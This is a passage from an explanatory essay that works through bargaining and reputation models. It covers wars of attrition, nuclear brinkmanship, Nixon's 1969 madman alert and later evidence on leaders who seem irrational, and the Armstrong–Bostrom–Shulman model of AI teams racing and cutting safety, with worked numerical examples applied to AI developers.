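In an example with invented numbers, both players demand 0.75 and discount at 10 percent a year, so each concession rate is 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.05 a year. Player 1 has a 10 percent chance of being committed, and player 2 has a 1 percent chance. Player 1 would seem certain to be committed after 46 years, and player 2 only after 92. Player 2 therefore concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.9. Because a committed player 2 never concedes, a flexible player 2 must concede at once 91 percent of the time.

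| Chance that player 1 is committed | Chance that player 2 is committed | Probability that player 2 concedes at once | A flexible player 1 expects | A flexible player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A modest advantage in reputation helps a player a lot. Player 1 expects to gain twice as much when there is a 5 percent chance that its opponent is committed to never giving way as when there is a 10 percent chance. This gives leaders a motive to look unreasonable, as Richard Nixon tried to do with a nuclear alert in 1969.

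When the players are evenly matched, pretending to be committed only wastes value. In the bottom row neither concedes at the start, and half of such disputes are still unsettled after about seven years. (The unit of time is arbitrary, so if the players discounted at 10 percent a month, it would be seven months.) A flexible player expects 0.25, exactly what it would have had by giving in on the first day. On average, delay destroys more than half of the value of the prize, even though both players are committed in only one case in a hundred. Abreu and Gul show that in a symmetrical contest the loss always exceeds 2α − 1, so larger demands waste more.

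### Patience, greed and very rare fanatics

Besides reputation, a player benefits from having an impatient opponent, who loses more from each day of waiting. Demanding more weakens a player's position. Suppose both players have a 10 percent chance of being committed and are equally patient, but one demands 0.9 of the total and the other 0.75. The greedier player concedes at once with a probability of about 0.75. Accepting its demand would leave the opponent only 0.1, so the opponent has little to lose by holding out.

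The outcome becomes more lopsided as committed types become rarer. If both players demand 0.75 and one is twice as impatient as the other, the impatient one concedes at once with probability 1 − √z, where z is each player's chance of being committed. That probability is 0.68 when z is 10 percent, 0.9 when it is 1 percent and 0.99 when it is one in ten thousand. Abreu and Gul prove that as z approaches zero for both players at the same rate, delay disappears unless the two sides are perfectly matched. If there are committed types for a wide range of demands, the shares end up in inverse proportion to the players' impatience, so someone who discounts at 10 percent gets two thirds against someone who discounts at 20 percent. A very small chance of stubbornness on both sides therefore produces a quick settlement in this model, although it could make a wasteful race certain in Baliga and Sjöström's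 model of an arms race.

The result doesn't depend on who makes offers or in what order, provided that offers can be frequent, but it requires the committed types to be completely rigid. Abreu and Gul describe an exception. Suppose some players demand 0.75 but would secretly accept anything above 0.6. Their opponent can offer slightly more than 0.6, and these players will take it. A flexible player who expects to get 0.65 in ordinary bargaining will turn the offer down. Refusing a reasonable offer would then be a sign of flexibility, so flexible players would lose their incentive to imitate the committed types.

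Laboratory evidence supports the central prediction. In Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's *Bargaining and reputation* (2015), participants imitated obstinate types when these were present in the game, though some instead opened with demands that accommodated them. Abreu and Gul's theory does not account for people who start out accommodating, although they are probably common in real negotiations.

### When waiting risks a catastrophe

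So far, delay has only reduced the value of the prize. Schelling imagined a sealed box that spins a roulette wheel every day until the other side meets a demand, and starts a world war if a certain number comes up. Adding such a box to Abreu and Gul's model changes who wins.

Suppose that while neither player has conceded, there is a chance h per year of a catastrophe that ends the bargaining and costs player i an amount Li. A year of waiting now costs player i the expected damage as well as the delay, and the balance between waiting and conceding becomes

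λj = [ri(1 − αj) + h(1 − αj + Li)] / (αi + αj − 1).

These numbers are again only illustrative. Both players demand 0.75, discount at 10 percent a year and have a 10 percent chance of being committed. The risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year. Player 1 is reckless and regards the catastrophe as a loss of 1, no worse than losing the whole prize, while player 2 regards it as a loss of 99. Player 1 would have to hold out for just over a year to look certainly committed, and player 2 for about 31 years. Player 2 therefore concedes at once with probability 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.9 set by the 10 percent chance that player 2 is committed. The players are equally patient and start with the same reputation for stubbornness, so player 1's advantage comes from player 2's greater fear of catastrophe.

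If both players are equally afraid, the danger speeds up the bargaining. With a loss of 10 on each side, the contest ends within about 9 years rather than 46, but it has a nearly 3 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. About a third of that risk comes from encounters between two committed types, who simply fail to agree in the original model but here are certain to suffer the catastrophe eventually.

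These calculations assume that each player knows exactly how much the other fears the catastrophe. The political scientist Robert Powell studied crises in which states don't know this. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, treated a confrontation between two states that can destroy each other as a series of bargaining moves under uncertainty. The central idea is resolve, the greatest risk of disaster that a state would run to win rather than give way. In the example above, a player who was sure that its opponent would eventually yield would accept any risk below

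(αi + αj − 1) / (αi + Li),

which is 29 percent for the reckless player and half of 1 percent for the cautious one.

Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that the state with more resolve may not win. States act on what they believe about each other, so a resolute state may back down if it wrongly thinks its opponent is even more resolute. An increase in a state's resolve can also make it less likely to prevail and lower its expected payoff. Powell also found that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. This qualifies the arms race model, in which making one side's reluctance public was enough to stop fear from spreading.

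States in a crisis also choose how much force to use, and more force may improve their odds of winning while raising the risk of disaster. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds this choice to the theory. Powell concludes that a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more resolved side. When extra force adds more to the danger, large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely.

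The passage of time can instead encourage aggression. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, assumes that a conventional war between nuclear powers carries a constant risk of accidental escalation while it lasts. Evenly matched armies fight for longer and so run a greater total risk, which gives each side a reason to seek a quick, one-sided victory. Schram suggests that this helps to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully. The shared risk can strengthen deterrence by making a challenger less keen to start a war, but it can also weaken deterrence by making the defender less willing to fight back, and a challenger who knows this may be bolder.

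### Two developers and a slowdown

Two AI developers might agree that somebody should slow down, but each want the other to do most of it. The prize they are bargaining over is their combined gain from an agreed slowdown. A developer that demands 0.75 of the prize is asking its rival to accept a longer pause or a tighter limit in return for the remaining quarter. Until one accepts the other's terms, both keep racing and the risk of a shared catastrophe continues.

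In such a contest, a developer benefits from appearing unable to stop. It might point to promises it has made to investors, or to a government that will not let it fall behind a foreign competitor. These constraints may well be real, and by Schelling's argument real ones are the most useful. A developer that sincerely warns of catastrophe weakens its position, because it shows its rival how much it would give to end the race. It therefore has a reason to keep its worst estimates to itself. This is a bad incentive, because developers are the most likely to notice that something is going wrong.

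However, Abreu and Gul's negotiators get nothing until they agree, whereas AI developers can earn money and gain ground while they argue. With the numbers used above, the reckless player loses about 0.04 of the prize for each year of waiting. If another year of racing is worth more than that to a reckless developer, it has no reason ever to concede, even if it is entirely flexible. Outsiders could distinguish it from a committed type only if something made racing less profitable. A cautious developer loses about 1.02 of the prize a year in the example, so it would hold out only if each year of racing were worth more than the entire prize.

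That last figure also assumes that conceding ends the danger, which may not be true. A nuclear crisis is over when one state backs down, but a developer that slows down is still exposed to its rival's accidents. Fear of an accident therefore gives it less reason to give way, so the reckless developer's advantage shrinks. Conceding would help a cautious developer most if its own work were the main source of risk, or if its rival had been speeding up only to keep pace with it.

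A race may also involve more than two developers. If an agreement needs all of them and each opponent has an independent 10 percent chance of being committed, a developer facing five opponents has a 41 percent chance of meeting at least one that will never sign. Flexible developers may also hold back in the hope that someone else will concede instead. And a developer that negotiates separately with several others can use each negotiation as a further excuse for refusing concessions in the rest. Schelling observed that a union dealing with many employers can credibly say that it would have to extend a concession to all of them, while an employer that deals with only one union cannot.

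Demands in the AI race are hard to define. The buyer's bet works because $16,000 is a single number that the seller can check. "Slowing down" could mean using less computing power, delaying releases or giving up certain lines of research, and a developer could reasonably claim to have done so while its rival saw no change. If neither side can say what would count as giving way, a developer that seems to be holding out may have misunderstood the demand, so its behavior reveals little about whether it is committed.

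Public promises and refusals are also less binding than the model requires, since a board can replace a chief executive and a company can rewrite its policy. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies negotiators who try to bind themselves without knowing whether they will succeed. As their power to bind themselves approaches zero, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution. This standard formula divides the gains according to each side's bargaining weight and what it would have without a deal. Stubborn announcements by AI companies may therefore matter less than how well each company would do if talks failed.

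The most serious difficulty is that a rival may be unable to verify a concession. In Abreu and Gul's model, conceding hands over a share of the prize and ends the contest. But a developer that can continue in secret could announce a slowdown immediately without giving anything up, so its rival would have no reason to believe it or to stop racing. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to commit to refusing a compromise. Schelling pointed out that negotiators can stake their reputation on such a refusal only if outsiders can see both the original offer and the final result. A developer that can slow down quietly cannot claim that it could not bear the loss of face. Inspections would make a slowdown believable, but they would also make it easier for each developer to stake its reputation on refusing one.

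## Leaders who tried to seem irrational: Nixon's 1969 nuclear alert and later tests

In the bargaining model, a player gains by seeming unlikely ever to give way, whether or not the impression is true. Richard Nixon tried to give this impression in his first year as US president, to get North Vietnam to accept a peace that left South Vietnam, an American ally, in place. His chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, later recalled that Nixon called his approach the "madman theory". In the passage that McManus quotes from Haldeman's memoir, Nixon wants the North Vietnamese to hear that he is obsessed with communism, nobody can restrain him when he is angry, and he has his hand on the nuclear button.

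### The alert of October 1969

Nixon hoped to influence North Vietnam through Moscow. In February 1969 he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviet Union supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons and had great influence there. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002), a collection of declassified documents, traces how he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tried to use that influence. Military planners proposed faking a nuclear escalation against North Vietnam, but Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous. In March Nixon began secretly bombing communist bases in Cambodia, partly as a signal. The peace talks in Paris remained deadlocked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. On 27 September, while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, Nixon made a prearranged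 phone call with the message for Dobrynin that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

A few days later Nixon ordered the Pentagon to raise the readiness of American nuclear forces. The alert lasted nearly three weeks and ended on 30 October. Bombers went on higher alert, the navy sent as many nuclear missile submarines to sea as it could, and warships manoeuvred from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. On 26 October bombers carrying nuclear weapons were due to start flying circuits over eastern Alaska. The administration hid the alert from the American public and from allies, and didn't tell the commanders who carried out the orders what the purpose was.

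The White House wanted the Soviets to notice the alert without being alarmed, which is an odd aim for a leader trying to look mad. Planners considered extra reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border but rejected them because they might cause an incident. Commanders also changed the operation for their own reasons. Sagan and Suri found that commanders resisted some of the president's orders, ignored others, and carried out still others more vigorously than he had intended. Part of what the Soviets saw therefore reflected the habits and interests of the American armed forces, and Soviet analysts could not easily have told which part.

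By 22 October the Pentagon knew that the Soviet navy had seen American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended continuing the exercise. When Dobrynin had asked to see Nixon the week before, Kissinger hoped the request might mean a "big break" on Vietnam, but none came. The political scientists Seitz and Talmadge write in Lawfare that the Soviets detected the alert but could not work out what it meant. There is some evidence that Soviet leaders took it as a warning over their border conflict with China.

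Even the American purpose is still uncertain. Burr and Kimball's best evidence is a diary entry for 17 October, in which Haldeman wrote that Kissinger had "signal-type activity" under way around the world to jar the Soviets and North Vietnamese. The entry makes the Vietnam explanation likely. But *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2011) reports that the U.S. State Department's historians, who gave the alert a chapter in their official collection of documents, found no definitive explanation. If historians with access to secret American files could not be sure, Soviet officials had little chance of guessing correctly during the alert.

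Sagan and Suri (2003) judge in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that the operation was ineffective and dangerous. It is less conclusive as a test of the madman theory, because Moscow never connected the alert with a particular demand. A frightened opponent might still concede nothing if it doesn't know what would end the danger. Kissinger still believed in the idea in 1972, when he described the approach in a conversation as raising the stakes until the other side thought Nixon might be mad enough to escalate much further (National Security Archive, 2015).

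### Being believed, and being able to reassure

A threat works only if its target thinks the leader might carry it out. The target must also think it will be safe if it complies. Suppose complying costs the target D and a war would cost it W. The target expects war with probability q if it refuses and probability r if it complies. It complies only if

D < (q − r)W.

Leaders want a reputation for madness because it raises q. But it may also raise r, and the gap between q and r is what matters.

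McManus separates leaders with extreme aims from those who act without weighing consequences, and also asks whether opponents expect either trait all the time or only on certain issues or under provocation. A leader who would accept any loss to gain one province, but is moderate about everything else, can make a frightening threat and still be trusted to stop once he has the province. Opponents can't trust a leader to stop if he wants more whatever he gets. Complying also does little to protect them from a leader who might attack on impulse at any time.

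The table uses McManus's four types and her historical examples, but the probabilities are invented. It sets D = 1 and W = 20, so the target complies only if the gap is above 5 percentage points.

| How opponents see the leader | Example | War if they refuse | War if they comply | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme aims on one issue | Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | 40% | 1% | Comply |
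| Rash when provoked | Khrushchev over Berlin | 15% | 2% | Comply |
| Extreme aims on everything | Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush | 40% | 38% | Refuse |
| Unstable all the time | Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan | 15% | 14% | Refuse |

If the target lost 3 instead of 1 by complying, the gap would have to exceed 15 points. The target would then defy the leader who is rash when provoked but still give in to the one with extreme aims on a single issue. This agrees with McManus's prediction that both reputations can help in a crisis, the second more than the first, while the two permanent kinds of madness do harm.

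In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. British officials privately called him half mad, but after meeting him, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus argues that the British came to see Hitler as a calculating man with extreme aims, and that they gave way partly because they believed, or hoped, that he only wanted to unite Germans. They were wrong, and six months later he occupied Prague. His success had depended on seeming reasonable about everything else, and he could not exploit that impression without destroying it.

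McManus chose her four cases to illustrate the theory, and they also differed in other ways, such as how determined the opponents were. The cases make it plausible that the type of madness matters, but they cannot show how much.

A concession can also weaken the side that makes it. McManus describes a formal model she built with Andrew Kydd, in which a state may attack even after its demand has been met. If war would do that state little harm, its threats are easy to believe, but the target has more reason to fear an attack after conceding and hesitates to give up anything that would help it resist. Sometimes the target prefers to fight at once, before the other side grows stronger.

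### How leaders with a reputation for madness fared

McManus (2020) tested the theory statistically in *Crazy Like a Fox?* She measured each leader's reputation by how news reports described them, and used the previous year's reputation to predict conflict. In one analysis, she examined whether a rival started a military dispute with the leader, meaning a threat, show or use of force, using 62,384 observations that each covered a pair of leaders in one year. In another, she examined whether the target in each of 759 disputes responded with military action. These are corrected results, which replaced the originals after McManus found an error in her data on military strength.

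Her estimates are easier to read as probabilities. Take a pair of states whose risk of a new dispute would otherwise be 0.7 percent a year, and a dispute in which the target would otherwise have a 42 percent chance of fighting back. Both figures are the averages in her data. Her coefficients then imply the following:

| Leader's reputation for madness | A rival starts a dispute with the leader in a given year | The target fights back when the leader starts a dispute |
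|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.1% | 35% (not a statistically significant difference) |
| Strong | 6.0% | 59% |

The first column of percentages rises steeply as a frightening reputation grows, whereas it would fall if such a reputation deterred attacks. The increase for strong reputations holds in nearly all of McManus's alternative tests. Allowing for statistical error, the 6 percent could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 percent.

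Leaders also acquire such reputations by getting into conflicts, which may explain some of the association. To account for this, McManus controls for disputes each leader had recently started. The results still depend heavily on a few leaders. Of the 20 observations that affect the first analysis most, 12 involve Saddam Hussein.

The evidence that a strong reputation for madness makes opponents fight back is much weaker. Leaders with such a reputation started only about 14 of the 759 disputes. The effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five years, or when she leaves out quotations in the news reports. When she keeps only disputes in which the challenger wanted to change the status quo, the estimate changes sign, though it is too imprecise to mean much. It is safer to conclude that a strong reputation has no proven benefit in a crisis than that it makes opponents resist.

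A slight reputation for madness did make the target significantly less likely to fight back when the challenger had less than about 40 percent of the two sides' combined military strength. For a challenger with 20 percent, the coefficients imply that the chance of the target fighting back fell from 42 to about 15 percent.

McManus argues that weaker countries have the advantage because they can do less with what they win, so an opponent can give way without much fear of what comes next. She calls the support for this mixed because, in her analysis of who starts disputes, a reputation for madness does more harm to weaker leaders than to stronger ones.

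News reports that call a leader crazy seldom specify whether the leader has extreme aims on one issue or is generally unstable. Statistics based on these reports therefore can't separate the two, and the claim that extreme aims help a leader while general instability hurts still depends on theory and a handful of cases.

### What the public makes of a mad leader

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. This avoids the problem that real leaders with a reputation for madness differ from other leaders in many other ways. Schwartz (2023) ran five such experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* Seeming mad gave leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign opponents, which is more support for the theory than most earlier research had found. It also hurt them significantly at home.

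Seeming mad can also weaken a president's position in negotiations. As Schwartz explained in an article for Responsible Statecraft, Americans are likely to disapprove of such a president, and foreign leaders may then doubt that he can keep up the pressure. Nixon avoided this problem by keeping the alert secret, but that also made it harder for him to communicate what he wanted.

McManus also used surveys. According to *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of one of her lectures published by the Shanghai business school CEIBS, perceived madness makes threats more believable but promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation is very strong. This fits the formula above, in which q and r rise together. But people imagining a crisis risk nothing by their answers, and a government deciding whether to give way has intelligence reports and advisers who may know the other leader personally.

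### Trump, and the best case for unpredictability

Donald Trump has used the strategy openly. He said in 2016 that the United States needed to be unpredictable, and Seitz and Talmadge (2020) attribute his approach partly to a belief that surprising behaviour and extreme preferences are useful. Defenders can point to the gains from his 2025 tariffs. The European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower trade barriers if he removed the tariffs, and Britain made limited concessions in a trade deal. Schwartz counts these as successes but expects the strategy's disadvantages to limit what Trump can achieve.

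Theory and experiments also offer some support for feigning madness. McManus cites a model by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo in which a rational leader sometimes does better by pretending to be crazy, and psychological experiments in which negotiators won concessions by showing anger or swinging between emotions. A defender could add that the failed attempts were badly executed. McManus also cites Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders never convinced their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats. If so, these failures tell us little about what would happen when an opponent believed the act.

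The tariff example gives the madman theory less support than it seems to. A president can impose tariffs at a cost his country can bear, and Trump had already done so, so people could take his threat seriously without thinking him mad. The theory is meant for the harder problem of making a threat credible when carrying it out would be so destructive that no sane leader would do it.

Defenders have more trouble with reassurance. Seitz and Talmadge argue that a leader who keeps changing tactics and breaks agreements to extract more gives his negotiating partners no reason to concede and good reasons to stand firm. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) describes this pattern in Trump's policy towards Iran, where further military action followed each announcement that peace was near. The article suggests that Trump may be sane and using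 openly and regularly a method that Nixon used selectively and in secret. But if fighting resumes whatever Iranian leaders do, they gain nothing by complying, whether Trump is acting on impulse or by design.

A leader also undermines the method if he explains that he is being unpredictable on purpose, because this reveals that he is calculating. Years of erratic behavior may convince opponents that he really is erratic, but by then they are likely to see the trait as permanent, and McManus expects that perception to do harm.

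### Threats over AI projects

A government that threatened to attack a rival's AI project would face the same two conditions, and the evidence gives it some reason to keep the threat narrow. If it were known to care intensely about one kind of AI project and to behave predictably otherwise, it could make a frightening threat and still be trusted to leave the rival alone once the project had stopped. It would also have to say exactly what it wanted stopped, because a rival could connect an unexplained threat with the wrong dispute, as the Soviets apparently did with the 1969 alert. China and the United States have several disputes besides AI.

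Reassuring a rival that no further demands will follow may be harder in an AI race than it was over the Sudetenland or Berlin. If advanced AI brings as much power as its developers expect, a state that gives up its project also gives up some of its ability to resist the next demand. Kydd and McManus's model suggests that such a state would hesitate to give in even if it fully believed the threat. No case in McManus's data involves a concession of this kind, so the size of the effect is unknown.

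Her findings are even weaker evidence about companies, which cannot threaten each other with armies. As in bargaining over a slowdown, a competitor that slows down is still exposed to a reckless developer's accidents. If that danger is the same whether or not the competitor slows down, it raises q and r equally and the gap between them stays the same, so the developer's reputation gives competitors no reason to slow down.

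## A race between AI teams when one team ignores safety

A developer that ignores safety can change its rivals' behaviour without threatening anyone, because they may have to cut their own precautions to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this kind of contest. Each team chooses how much safety to give up, whereas the countries in the RAND model choose only whether to accelerate. All the teams are rational and have the same aims, yet they often end up with a high risk of disaster.

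### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

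μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If μ is below 1, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them. If μ is 10, skipping every precaution makes up for a capability gap of only a tenth of the full range.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high without hatred. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that it also depends on how much the technology would harm the security of whoever comes second.

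Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the team gains εes/μ. In return, its own AI becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. That costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

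s = μ / (en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level s of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If e falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the risk disappears. With five teams and e still at 0.5, s is 0.4 and the risk is 60 percent. Each of the five teams is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI dangerous, though the effect of extra competitors varies between models.

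Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. If one extends their formula to two teams with e = 2 and μ = 1, each team still keeps a safety level of 0.25 because it wants its own project to succeed. But a losing team in the model cannot act on its preference for disaster, for instance by sabotaging the winner's safeguards. Both later models of international races also cap enmity at the point where defeat is as bad as disaster.

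### How information adds to the risk

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut safety the most because they are the least likely to win otherwise.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. This is worthwhile only if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, the value to the runner-up of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. With an enmity e of 0.5 and a lead Δ of 0.1, it keeps a safety level of only 0.2.

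Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
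| Five teams, μ = 3, e = 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When capabilities are secret, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker. When capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are very capable. Public knowledge is therefore worse than secrecy when capability matters a lot and enmity is high. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep their progress private in those conditions, but acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

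### Adding a team that takes no precautions

All of these results assume that every team reasons the same way. The calculations in the rest of this part use Armstrong and colleagues' rules, except that one of the two teams always chooses s = 0. These calculations are not in the 2013 paper.

The new team is a committed type. It is also irrational by the model's own payoffs, because its AI is certain to cause a disaster and it would do better to lose to a careful rival. A real team might behave like this if it were convinced the danger was imaginary.

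Take μ = 1 and e = 0.5, where two ordinary teams choose full safety and there is no disaster. If the careful team keeps s = 1 against the reckless one, its score can never be above 0 and it always loses. With a lower s, it wins if its capability exceeds the reckless team's by more than s, which has a probability of (1 − s)²/2. It gets nothing if the reckless team wins. Its expected payoff is therefore

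s(1 − s)² / 2,

which is highest at s = 1/3. The careful team then wins 22 percent of the time, and a third of its victories are safe. Disaster follows in about 93 percent of races.

Enmity no longer affects the careful team's choice. The team would choose s = 1/3 even if it were delighted for somebody else to build a safe AI, because the reckless team has no safety and losing to it means disaster. The careful team's payoff is exactly the probability of avoiding disaster, so a regulator who cared only about safety, and could control only that team, would also tell it to choose s = 1/3. Keeping full safety would raise the risk of disaster from 93 to 100 percent.

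This makes it hard to judge a developer by its precautions alone. An outsider would see two teams neglecting safety, although one of them has chosen the safest option it has. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity between teams through trust, shared technology and joint projects. In this race, those measures would help only if they changed what the reckless team does.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that whoever is willing to abandon safety may be the first to build superintelligence. In this example, the reckless team wins 78 percent of the time, though on average it is no more capable than its rival. Its wins account for 78 of the 93 percentage points of risk, and the other 15 come from the careful team's own cuts to safety.

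A less extreme rival does less damage. If its safety is fixed at r, the careful team's best reply is (1 + 2r)/3.

| Reckless team's safety | Careful team's best reply | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 44% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 93% |

When its rival reduces safety, the careful team reduces its own by only two thirds as much, so the two teams don't push each other to the lowest possible level of safety.

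It also helps if the careful team is likely to be much more capable. When μ rises to 3 for both teams, the careful team can return to full safety, but disaster still follows 78 percent of the time. Raising μ further cannot bring the risk below 50 percent unless the careful team has a lead, because two equally capable teams are equally likely to win.

Information now reduces the danger. With μ = 1, the risk falls from 93 to 92 percent if the careful team learns its own capability, and to 83 percent if it also learns its rival's, because it can then keep as much safety as its lead allows when it is ahead. Information increased the danger in the original model because both teams reacted to it, but here the other team chooses s = 0 whatever it learns.

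### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. If both count equally, two ordinary teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 25 percent. Each team takes fewer precautions because its rival gets part of the benefit.

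The same change makes the race with a reckless team safer. The careful team's precautions now reduce the risk even when it loses, so it goes back to full safety and the risk falls from 93 to 50 percent. However, averaging the two dangers may be wrong. If either AI could cause a disaster on its own, one with no safety would make disaster certain, however careful the other team was.

Another assumption is that each additional precaution slows a team by the same amount. Suppose instead that a team with safety level s loses s² from its score, so that the first precautions slow it least and the last ones most. Two ordinary teams then stop at a safety level of about 0.71, which gives a risk of 29 percent where there had been none. When one team is reckless, the risk falls slightly, to 86 percent. If a team loses √s instead, so that the first precautions slow it most, the risk is zero with two ordinary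 teams and 97 percent with a reckless one. The shape of the trade-off therefore affects the risk more in a race between ordinary teams than in one that includes a reckless team. Some precautions might also make an AI more reliable and so more useful, in which case a team that ignored them would slow itself down.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also implies that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. A team that expected to escape the worst of it would accept more risk.

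So far, the careful team has also been certain that its rival is reckless. Suppose instead that it assigns this a probability q, and that otherwise its rival is an ordinary team with the same doubts. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, both ordinary teams keep full safety if q is below 1/3. If q is between 1/3 and about 0.71, they may either keep full safety or cut it to 1/(3q), depending on what each expects of the other. If q is higher, they always cut safety.

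A slight suspicion that the rival is reckless therefore has no effect here, whereas a 1 percent share of committed builders could set off the arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Giving up a little safety hardly helps against a reckless team, since lowering s from 1 to 0.9 gives the careful team only a 0.5 percent chance of winning. A large cut would help more, but it would sacrifice safety needlessly if the rival turned out to be careful.

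In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern when firms can observe each other over time. In their model, each of two firms keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good, and the other firm learns of this only after a delay. Either firm might be committed to never stopping. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, both always race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, the probability that two rational firms race forever falls rapidly as trust increases.

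In one numerical example, firms need surprisingly little trust. With an average delay of two units of time, racing is inevitable only if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational. High trust begins at about 17 percent. These thresholds are low because a continuing race would lead to disaster after one unit of time on average, so a firm loses little by stopping even if its rival carries on. If the danger were smaller, a firm would give up more by stopping and would need more trust.

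Faster news about whether the other firm has stopped can make matters worse unless it is fast enough. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. Stopping together is possible if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Below about 0.56, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and rely on the other to follow.

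### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If one of two states has a score d higher than the other's, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) rather than enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent of the time if m is 10. As m approaches infinity, the results match the 2013 model.

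Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, are still at least as safe as states that know only their own. But public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is very high. In an example with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time.

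Below that point, two states that know they are close have less reason to cut corners, since luck may decide the race anyway. States that can't see each other's progress are slower to become more careful, because each may still fear that it is behind. Armstrong and colleagues' case for secrecy therefore depends on the best-placed team being nearly certain to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows how a false belief can speed up a race, but missile counts only roughly indicate how much safety either side gave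 up.

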